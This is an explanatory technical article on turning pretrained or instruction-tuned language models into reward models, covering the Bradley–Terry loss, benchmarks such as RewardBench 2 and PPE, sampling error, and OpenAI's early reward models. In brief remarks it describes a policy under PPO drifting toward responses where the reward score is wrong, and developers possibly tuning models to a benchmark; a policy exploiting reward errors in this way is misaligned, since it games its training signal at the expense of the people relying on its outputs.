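# Building reward models from pretrained language models: the role of instruction tuning before preference training

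## How a language model becomes a reward model

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to score text. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. A higher number means that people are more likely to prefer the response. Developers use these numbers to pick the best of several responses from another language model, or to train that model to write better ones.

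Reward models are a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They exist because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. A program can check whether a sum is right, but it cannot easily check whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is warranted. People can say which of two answers they prefer, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes data on these preferences as the proxy signal developers use when they cannot write an exact loss function.

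Developers usually build a reward model by taking a saved language model, called the starting checkpoint, and training it further on preference data. The starting checkpoint may have gone through only pretraining, or also instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests. Developers have used both kinds of checkpoint, and the reasons for preferring one depend on how each training stage changes the model's weights.

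### What each stage of training optimizes

Pretraining fits a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. For a text with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretraining}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

The pretraining loss falls when the model gives more probability to the token that comes next, and it contains no term for the quality of an answer. A pretrained model given a question may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet, because both occur in the training text.

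Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues training the model on example prompts paired with good responses. As Lambert explains, the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt so that only the response tokens count. This makes the model more likely to produce responses like the examples, but the training includes no bad responses for comparison.

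Preference training introduces a comparison between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses. A human annotator or another language model has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model scores both responses without having to write anything, and its loss depends only on the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

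### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever selects the actions. Here the policy is the language model that writes the responses, and each action is a token. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes uses of reward models throughout the later training of a policy, from curating data to reinforcement learning.

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest of these. The policy writes $N$ responses to one prompt, the reward model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and the system keeps the response with the highest score:

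$$j^* = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r_j$$

This selection does not change the policy's weights. In rejection sampling, developers make the same kind of selection over many prompts and then fine-tune a model on the chosen responses.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more probable. PPO limits the size of each step. In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model with which the policy began, so that the training maximizes

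$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its starting point, KL a measure of how far the two have drifted apart and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. PPO also trains a value function, which estimates partway through a response how much reward the finished text will earn. A reward model of the usual kind scores only the finished text. PPO is a harder test of a reward model than best-of-N, because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises the score, including directions in which the score is wrong.

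Two other methods train a policy without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to preference pairs and uses the policy's probabilities as an implicit reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right, which works for mathematics problems or for instructions with a checkable constraint. A later reward model can start from a checkpoint produced by either method.

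### The conversion, step by step

For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's family of openly released models, has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. It represents each token internally as a vector of 4,096 numbers.

Developers first combine the prompt and response into one sequence with a chat template, a fixed pattern that marks who is speaking. If the prompt asks for the capital of France and the response names Paris, the sequence consists of a start marker, a user label, the question, an end-of-turn marker, an assistant label, the answer, and a final end marker. Both responses in a preference pair go into the same template after the same prompt, so the two sequences are identical until the first token where the responses differ. An instruction-tuned checkpoint comes with a template from its training, but developers have to supply one for a pretrained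 checkpoint, and the template's markers may be rare or absent in the pretraining text.

The sequence then runs through the transformer, the network that makes up nearly all of the model. Each layer updates the vector at every position using only that position and the ones before it. The last layer outputs one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. Only the last token's hidden state can depend on the complete response, so the reward model uses that one. Training software pads short sequences so that all sequences in a batch have the same length. Lambert's sample code therefore counts the real tokens in each sequence and takes the hidden state at the last of them.

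What happens next separates a reward model from a text generator. In the original model, an output layer turns the hidden state into one number for every entry in the vocabulary. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the change as swapping a matrix of shape [d_model, vocab_size] for one of shape [d_model, 1], where d_model is the length of the hidden state. In the Llama example the old matrix holds about 524 million weights (4,096 × 128,000). Its replacement, the reward head, holds 4,096. The score is

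$$r_\theta(x,y) = w \cdot h + b$$

with $h$ the hidden state at the last token, $w$ the 4,096 weights of the head and $b$ a single constant, which some implementations leave out. Lambert's code keeps the old output layer in place and attaches the head beside it, but the score does not pass through the old layer, so the result is the same.

Finally, developers train the whole network, not just the head, on preference pairs. With the old output layer removed, the reward model begins this training with roughly 7.5 billion weights from the starting checkpoint and about four thousand new ones. Lambert says developers most commonly make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

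It is less certain how much preference training changes that inheritance. Riggs and Brinkmann suggest, in what they call an unsubstantiated hypothesis, that most of the features a reward model uses already exist after pretraining, and that preference training mainly adjusts and recombines them. Their experiment used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal vectors into more interpretable components, on a reward model of about 7 billion parameters. Components for web addresses lowered the score, and components for an exchange of thanks raised it. A commenter then counted strings in the preference data and found that "https://" appeared only in the preferred response in 199 pairs and only in the dispreferred one in 940. The model may plausibly have learned to recognize web addresses in pretraining and to score them lower from the preference pairs. But the experiment did not compare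 the reward model with its starting checkpoint, so it cannot show where the components came from.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual loss for preference training comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Some reward models instead have regression heads that predict ratings, and others estimate whether a final answer, or each reasoning step, is correct. Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry version as the most common and derives it as follows.

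Suppose that each response $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $i$ to $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A network produces scores that can be negative, so one writes each strength as an exponential, $p_i = e^{r_i}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

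where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Put the other way round, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the first response.

Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. Maximizing the average logarithm of that probability is the same as minimizing its negative, so for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ the loss is

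$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)$$

Papers also write this as $\log(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, which is the same quantity. Its slope with respect to the margin $\Delta$ is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - 1$$

Take a pair in which the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The margin is 0.8, and the model's probability for the annotator's choice is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. The loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$ and the gradient on the margin is $0.69 - 1 = -0.31$. The negative sign means that a larger margin would lower the loss, so the update pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, with equal force on each. The size of the push depends on how badly the model has ranked the pair:

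| Chosen score | Rejected score | Margin | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Gradient on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | −0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | −0.31 |
| 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

In the worked pair, the gradient for the head is $-0.31\,(h_c - h_r)$, where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. Training therefore moves the head towards whatever separates chosen from rejected responses in the hidden states. A small change may be enough if the starting checkpoint already represents that difference consistently across many prompts. Otherwise, the layers below the head have to change until they represent it consistently.

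Adding 5 to both scores in the worked pair gives 6.2 and 5.4. The margin is still 0.8, so the probability, the loss and the gradient are unchanged. A score therefore has no absolute meaning. The constant $b$ in the head cancels for the same reason and gets no gradient from this loss. Adding a different constant for each prompt would also leave the loss unchanged, so the loss gives no basis for comparing a score of 3 on a poem with a score of 2 on a proof. Scores from two reward models don't share a scale either. When Malik and colleagues compared how different reward models judged the same responses, they first converted the scores to ranks. Doubling both scores in the worked pair, however, would double the margin and raise the probability to 0.83.

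If 69 of 100 annotators chose the first response, the average loss over their votes would be lowest at a margin of about 0.8, where the model gives that response a 69% probability of being preferred. But preference datasets often hold only one verdict per pair, and the loss on a single verdict keeps falling however large the margin gets. This helps explain the worry about overfitting when developers train on the same pairs repeatedly.

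The model has limits that more data cannot remove. Because it gives each response a single number, it cannot represent circular preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C and C over A. The loss also measures only how well the scores predict choices between two responses. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, calls this an objective mismatch, because developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately but want to use it to get a better policy.

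### Starting checkpoints and the term "base model"

The 8B version of Tülu 3, a set of models and training recipes from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The institute released the checkpoint from the end of each later training stage, so this one lineage (the chain of checkpoints from which a model descends) offers several starting points for a reward model.

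| Checkpoint | Last training stage | What that stage optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretraining | Probability of the next token in general text |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Instruction tuning | Probability of the tokens in example responses |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Direct preference optimization | Probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones |
| Tülu 3 8B | RLVR | Rate of answers that pass a program's check |

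Any of the four can receive a reward head. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of instruction tuning fairly well, because they differ only in that stage. The DPO checkpoint has already been trained on preference pairs, so a reward model that starts there gets preference training twice, first through DPO and then through reward model training. The same is true of a reward model that starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own finished assistant model, which Meta also trained on preferences even though its name suggests only instruction tuning.

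These differences are easy to miss because papers use "base model" in different senses. In most writing on language models the term means a model fresh from pretraining, but in work on reward models it often means whatever checkpoint the reward head was added to. Malik and colleagues use it as the heading for a column that includes pretrained, SFT, DPO, reinforcement-learning and Instruct checkpoints. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 40 "base models" that are all chat models, but later uses the term for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. A claim that the base model matters for reward modeling may therefore be about the model's family, its size or its stage of training.

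### Three hypotheses about instruction tuning

Instruction tuning never teaches a model to rank two responses, so it is not obvious that it should help a reward model. There are at least three hypotheses for why it could, and each predicts different experimental results.

Instruction tuning might help by teaching the model the dialogue format. Lambert describes it as the stage at which a model learns the question-and-answer form. Without this stage, a pretrained checkpoint would spend part of its preference training learning what the template's markers mean and that the second block of text responds to the first. Every preference pair uses the same format, whatever its subject, so if learning the format is the main benefit, the advantage of starting from an instruction-tuned model should shrink as the number of preference pairs grows and should be about the same for mathematics, safety and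 casual conversation.

A second possibility is that instruction tuning teaches skills that help the reward model. A model trained on worked solutions or well-judged refusals may have hidden states that better separate right solutions from wrong ones, or warranted refusals from unwarranted ones. Malik and colleagues propose that abilities from post-training (the stages after pretraining) carry over to the reward model, and Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that dense exposure to related examples explains why some categories gain more than others. If so, the gains should vary by domain according to the content of the instruction data. They should also persist when there are more preference pairs, unless those pairs teach the same skills. However, Riggs and Brinkmann guess that pretraining already provides most of the useful features, which would leave less for instruction tuning to add.

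The third hypothesis is that a reward model judges a policy's responses more reliably when it starts from the same checkpoint as the policy, or a close relative, because it has been trained on similar text. During PPO, the reward model scores text from only one policy, which is normally instruction-tuned. The gain should therefore appear when developers train a policy with the reward model, but may be small or missing on a benchmark that mixes responses from many systems. It should also depend on the pairing, so a starting checkpoint that helps with one policy should help less with a policy from another lineage.

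More than one of these hypotheses could be true, and some of their predictions overlap. An advantage from instruction tuning that shrinks with more preference data fits the format hypothesis, but it would also fit the skills hypothesis if the added pairs covered the missing skills. To tell the two apart, researchers need to compare starting checkpoints that differ in little besides instruction tuning, and break down the results by domain as well as by amount of preference data.

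## How reward models are evaluated

The three hypotheses about instruction tuning predict gains on different tests, so the choice of test matters. The tests range from scoring a few thousand stored responses, which takes the least compute, to training a new policy, which takes the most.

### Four tests, from cheapest to most expensive

Measuring held-out accuracy requires no new data. Developers set aside some preference pairs before training, then count how often the trained reward model scores the chosen response higher. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so the test measures how well a model trained from a given checkpoint learns one group of annotators' choices. Repeating the training and test with larger sets of training pairs gives the learning curve that the format hypothesis depends on.

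Disagreement among annotators, however, limits the held-out accuracy a reward model can reach. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling between 60 and 70% for older test sets from Anthropic and OpenAI. Held-out accuracy also doesn't show how the model will judge a policy's responses. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an evaluator of creative writing agreed with 79% of the held-out labels, which came from votes on pairs of stories. The paper limits that result to the original stories, because the result does not establish that people would agree with the evaluator about stories from a policy trained against it.

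A benchmark is a fixed public set of prompts and responses, usually divided by domain. Researchers can therefore use one to check whether starting from an instruction-tuned model helps with mathematics but not with safety, a result that would be consistent with the skills hypothesis. Benchmarks are also quick to run. Malik and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to run theirs on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model and 30 minutes on a 70-billion-parameter one.

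Best-of-N selection tests a reward model on one policy's mistakes. Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then selected its highest-scoring response to each prompt, and the researchers graded the selections. They had tried stronger policies first, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that the choice among them made little difference. A starting checkpoint can therefore look better or worse depending on which policy generated the responses.

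The most direct test of the lineage hypothesis is to use the reward model to train a policy, whose responses keep changing as it learns. Malik and colleagues did 17 such runs with PPO. Each took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, compared with 64 GPU-hours for one pass of reward model training at 8 billion parameters. Most comparisons of starting checkpoints rely on benchmarks because policy training takes so much compute. In the PPO runs, however, the reward models ranked differently than on Malik and colleagues' benchmark.

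### RewardBench and why it stopped separating models

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. It has 2,985 preference pairs in four sections. Most of the 358 Chat pairs set a strong model's response against a weaker model's. The 456 Chat Hard pairs include many rejected responses that look polished but answer a slightly different question. Safety has 740 pairs, some with requests that a model should refuse and others with harmless requests that contain alarming words. The 1,431 Reasoning pairs set correct code against code with a bug, or a human-written mathematics solution against a model's faulty one.

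RewardBench gives a reward model a point when it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one, so random guessing earns about 50%. The final score is the average of the section scores, with mathematics and code weighted equally within the Reasoning section. The 2024 version also included older preference test sets at half weight.

Much of *RewardBench* was easy from early on. The Allen Institute for AI's announcement of the benchmark named Starling-RM-34B as the best model, but that model had dropped to fifth in the paper's table from mid-2024. The new leader, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, averaged 90.8% over the four sections, and 18 of the top 20 open models scored above 90% on the Chat section. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives a reported score of 95.0 for a 70-billion-parameter model from INF Tech, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

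High scores also became harder to interpret because of contamination, the presence of test material in training data. RewardBench took most of its prompts from public evaluations, and developers of preference datasets drew on some of the same material. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that the developers of the Skywork preference dataset removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts, leaving about 80,000. A reward model trained on the earlier version could have learned the answers to some test items.

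If two reward models train on the same contaminated preference pairs, both may benefit, and the comparison between their starting checkpoints may still be valid. Contamination in the data used to train a checkpoint is a bigger problem. If the instruction data contained worked answers to the benchmark's coding problems, for example, the reward model built from the instruction-tuned checkpoint would outscore the one built from the pretrained checkpoint on code, and its advantage would look like a transferable skill.

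Malik and colleagues found indirect evidence that developers had tuned their models to RewardBench. Scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik's team had trained. The team calls this only a potential sign, and differences in training data could also contribute.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 makes the test harder by giving the reward model four responses to each prompt. In every domain except Ties, one response is right and three are wrong, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased messages that people sent to chatbots. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against twenty common evaluations of language models and found no overlap.

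| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | How the researchers set the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | It meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the constraint |
| Math | 183 | It solves the problem | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check |
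| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as the request warrants | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | Wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | It is any one of several valid answers | Written and checked by hand, with AI help |

The labels are not equally reliable. People checked every Math and Safety item, but in Factuality, language models judged the responses and people only spot-checked the verdicts. In Focus, people checked the method used to produce wrong responses, but not every item. The responses come from 20 models, plus some human writers. This variety matters because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built from or related models.

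Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because they must rank the right response above three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that ranks the right response above any given wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time ($0.9^3$) if the comparisons were independent. In practice the errors tend to cluster, since one low score for the right response can lose all three comparisons, so the expected figure is between 73% and 90%. A fall from 90 on RewardBench to 75 on RewardBench 2 therefore need not mean that the new questions are harder.

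Ties tests whether a reward model gives equally good answers similar scores. For example, one prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, and red and green are both right. Part of the score is for ranking every valid answer above every invalid one, and the rest is for keeping the gap between valid and invalid answers larger than the spread among the valid ones. If red scores 2.1, green 1.7 and brown 0.9, the valid answers differ by 0.4 and the lower one is 0.8 above brown, so the model passes both parts. If red scores 3.0, green 1.2 and brown 0.9, the ranking is still right, but red is 1.8 above green while green is only 0.3 above brown. A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward by replacing green with red than by replacing a wrong answer with green.

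The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 in Focus. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports an average without Ties, which does not fit the paper's setup, leaving 1,763 prompts. Omitting Ties can change a comparison considerably. In Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B by 2.0 points over all six domains, but by 4.2 without Ties.

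### PPE, RM-Bench and the agreement among benchmarks

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. In the human preference part, a reward model must predict which of two responses people voted for on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The correctness part uses five existing evaluations with checkable answers, such as MATH. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,038 human preference pairs and 2,555 correctness prompts with 32 responses each. The correctness part therefore works as a best-of-N test with the responses already written. Developers also use those five evaluations to guide language model training, which raises the risk of contamination.

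RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), it tests whether reward models detect small errors in content and whether they are biased towards polished presentation. In its hard cases, the wrong response is more polished than the right one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 88.9 on the easy cases and 42.1 on the hard ones, below the 50 expected from random guessing. Averaging the scores over the three difficulty levels would hide most of that weakness.

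Malik and colleagues tested the 17 reward models from their PPO runs on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. Every pair of benchmarks had a correlation between 0.89 and 0.98, but these figures may overstate how closely the benchmarks agree. Three of the 17 models were deliberately poor, including some trained on reversed preferences, and one of them scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2. Any sensible benchmark would rank such models last, which would raise the correlations.

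Recalculating from the published scores without those three models lowers RewardBench 2's correlation with RewardBench from 0.97 to 0.90, with RM-Bench from 0.96 to 0.78, with PPE correctness from 0.95 to 0.81, and with PPE human preference from 0.89 to 0.46. The remaining models differ by only 4 points on PPE human preference, so noise affects that correlation more, but the original figures still overstate how well one benchmark predicts the ranking of decent models on another.

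Rankings can differ even more between benchmarks when the reward models come from different developers. In Wang and colleagues' results, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 76.7 to FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM's 62.9 on RewardBench 2, but 52.3 to 63.1 on PPE human preference. A claim that one starting checkpoint is better should therefore name the benchmark, and it is stronger if the advantage appears on several.

### Sampling error and the choice of the best run

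A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited set of prompts. If a reward model gets a proportion $p_d$ of the $n_d$ prompts in domain $d$ right, the standard error of the six-domain average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6} \frac{p_d(1-p_d)}{n_d}}$$

One of Malik and colleagues' reward models, with an average of 68.2, gives these values:

| Domain | Score (%) | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
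|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 73.3 | 475 | 2.0 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 38.8 | 160 | 3.9 |
| Math | 57.9 | 183 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 89.8 | 450 | 1.4 |
| Focus | 88.9 | 495 | 1.4 |
| Ties | 60.6 | 102 | 4.8 |
| **Average** | **68.2** | **1,865** | **1.3** |

The 95% interval for the average runs from about 65.7 to 70.7, using an approximation that treats Ties as a simple proportion. Precise Instruction Following, Math and Ties contain 24% of the prompts but contribute 86% of the variance, because all domains are weighted equally. Weighting all prompts equally instead would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points.

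Two reward models tested on the same prompts tend to fail on the same ones, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is smaller than it would be if they were tested on separate sets. Only prompts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose that, of the 475 Factuality prompts, model A alone is right on 40 and model B alone on 30. A then leads by 10 prompts, or 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Treating the two results as independent would give a standard error of about 2.9 points. Calculating the smaller standard error requires results for each prompt, which papers that publish only domain averages do not provide.

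The calculation also leaves out randomness in training. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of runs with the same starting checkpoint, data, learning rate and number of passes. The scores within each pair differ by about 1 point (60.0 and 59.1, and 72.9 and 71.9). Two pairs are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest a standard deviation of around 0.7 points between runs.

Reporting only the best run makes a recipe look better than it is. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points across runs, the best of two equally good runs scores on average 0.4 points above the recipe's true mean, and the best of ten scores 1.1 above it. A starting checkpoint that gets ten runs would beat an equally good one that gets two by about 0.7 points on average. Malik and colleagues trained around 120 reward models of 8 billion parameters, and they report the best one for each combination of starting checkpoint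 and data.

Comparing checkpoints fairly requires some search over training settings. Nine of their runs, all on Tülu 3 8B SFT with the same preference data, scored between 49.8 and 63.5 depending on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. If every checkpoint were trained with the same fixed settings, a low score could easily reflect a bad learning rate rather than a bad checkpoint. It is fairer to give each checkpoint the same number of training runs, choose the settings on separate data, and then repeat the chosen run with several random seeds.

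### Leading scores in 2026

In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported one of the highest RewardBench 2 scores. Their system prompts a language model to consult rubrics and run checks before it picks a response, and has no reward head. It scored 85.0 with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, and 86.0 when it also received reference material for individual prompts, which the standard test does not provide.

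| Benchmark | High score | Model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.0 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, May 2026 |
| RewardBench 2 | 85.0 | Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | Chen and colleagues, June 2026 |
| RewardBench 2, models with a reward head | 84.1 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Chen and colleagues, June 2026 |
| RM-Bench | 96.0 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | *Patterning in Practice*, September 2026 |
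| PPE human preference | 70.6 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Wang and colleagues, September 2026 |
| PPE correctness | 75.1 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Wang and colleagues, September 2026 |

These are the best results in particular comparisons, each of which leaves out some strong models. For instance, Wang and colleagues did not include the Llama versions of Skywork-Reward-V2.

Some domains of RewardBench 2 are also nearly saturated. The Skywork model that scores 84.1 overall gets 98.4 on Focus and 96.7 on Safety, but only 66.3 on Precise Instruction Following, so most of the remaining room for improvement is in the smaller domains, which have the largest sampling errors. The Skywork model's average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is larger than Skill-RM's lead of 0.9. The two systems also differ in size, starting model and method, so the ranking at the top provides almost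 no evidence about which starting checkpoint is best.

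## OpenAI's and Meta's early reward models: different starting checkpoints

Developers often start a reward model from an instruction-tuned checkpoint by default. The practice is older than the benchmarks and dates to OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization. But in four projects between 2020 and 2024, OpenAI and Meta used four different kinds of starting checkpoint, and only one team reported comparing the alternatives.

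### From GPT-2 to the supervised summarizer

OpenAI's earlier reward models for text did not start from an instruction-tuned model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarize articles and to continue stories in a given style. Labelers picked the best of four responses to each prompt, and the reward model learned to give that response the highest score. The team built the reward model by adding a randomly initialized linear layer to the language model, reasoning that a reward model "needs to understand language". For summarization, they used the pretrained language model without further training. For the style tasks, they first trained it further to predict text from a collection of books, but did not train it to follow instructions.

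A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) added a supervised stage. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on Reddit posts paired with the posters' own summaries. They needed this summarizer anyway, to write summaries for labelers to compare and as the policy's starting point. They also started the reward model from it, without giving a reason.

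The supervised stage trained the model on one task in one layout. Each input listed the forum, the title and the post, then ended with "TL;DR:", and the reward model later received its summaries in the same layout. Stiennon and colleagues had to fill the prompt with examples to get summaries from a model that had only been pretrained. If the format hypothesis is right, starting from the supervised checkpoint should therefore have helped the reward model somewhat. But they did not report training a reward model from the pretrained checkpoint for comparison.

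Such a comparison would have needed several runs per checkpoint. The team tried at least seven learning rates, then repeated the training with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the reward model that did best on validation data. They used several seeds because the order of the data and the random initial weights of the reward head both affected the results.

They did measure the effect of data and model size, by training seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8.

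They also tested whether the supervised model could rank summaries without preference training, using the probability it gave each summary as a score. On summaries from policies trained with human feedback, these scores agreed with labelers no more than half the time, which is no better than chance, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. Larger supervised models did not reliably do better. The supervised model's hidden states may still have held relevant information that its probabilities did not reflect.

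The reward model also provided the starting weights for PPO's value function. This was a natural choice because the reward model scores finished summaries, and the value function has to predict that score partway through. Stiennon and colleagues found that a separate network for the value function worked better than one shared with the policy, but that experiment did not vary the reward model's starting checkpoint.

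### InstructGPT and the report of "similar results"

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from summaries to general requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on labelers' rankings for 33,000 prompts, and used PPO to produce the InstructGPT models.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" states in its main text that the reward model started from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, but an appendix states that the final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine public datasets, most of them for question answering. OpenAI's researchers attribute this mostly to "historical reasons" and report similar results when starting from GPT-3 itself or from the SFT model.

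The remark is weak evidence against a large benefit from instruction tuning. Ouyang and colleagues published no figures for the comparison, and they do not specify whether "results" refers to the reward model's accuracy or to the policies it trained, or how large a difference they would have called similar. Even a one-point difference in accuracy could matter, since doubling the number of comparisons in the summarization work raised accuracy by only slightly more than that.

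The amount of preference data may also have hidden a difference. The 33,000 prompts had between 6 and 36 pairs each, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs in total before the team dropped ties. With so many pairs, the format hypothesis predicts only a small advantage for the SFT checkpoint. The skills hypothesis could also explain the result if the model could learn the same skills from the rankings as from the demonstrations. This is possible because both sets combined prompts from OpenAI's customers with prompts written by labelers. The result would also look the same if instruction tuning made no difference with any amount of data.

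The order of the work may explain the "historical reasons". The team chose its final SFT models using a reward model's scores for their responses, so it needed a reward model before the SFT models were final.

OpenAI prepared the policies for the PPO runs separately, by fine-tuning GPT-3 for two passes over the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in, whereas the SFT models had 16 passes. The reward model and the 6-billion-parameter policy therefore had at most a pretrained checkpoint in common. The largest policy had 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as the reward model, and came from a different pretrained network. Labelers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 about 85% of the time, so PPO can work without a close match between reward model and policy, though a close match could still help.

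### Ranking four to nine responses

Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by asking labelers to rank between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses gives a verdict on every possible pair, and the number of pairs is

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, minus any ties.

These pairs are far from independent. Each of nine responses appears in eight of them, and some results follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response could contribute to as many as $K-1$ separate updates.

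They solved this by keeping all pairs from one prompt together in the same batch. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss for a prompt is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Dividing by the number of pairs gives a prompt with 36 pairs the same weight as a prompt with 6. A single update uses the whole ranking. If four responses start with equal scores, each pair has a gradient of −0.5 on its margin. The best response wins three pairs, so the upward push on its score is $3 \times 0.5 / 6 = 0.25$. The second-best wins two and loses one, for a net upward push of 0.08. The third and fourth get downward pushes of 0.08 and 0.25.

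This arrangement also saves computation because the network processes each response once and reuses the score in every pair, so nine responses need 9 passes instead of 72. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report that validation accuracy improved considerably once the overfitting stopped.

Even so, they could train for only one pass over the data, because with more passes the reward model quickly overfitted and its validation loss got visibly worse. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

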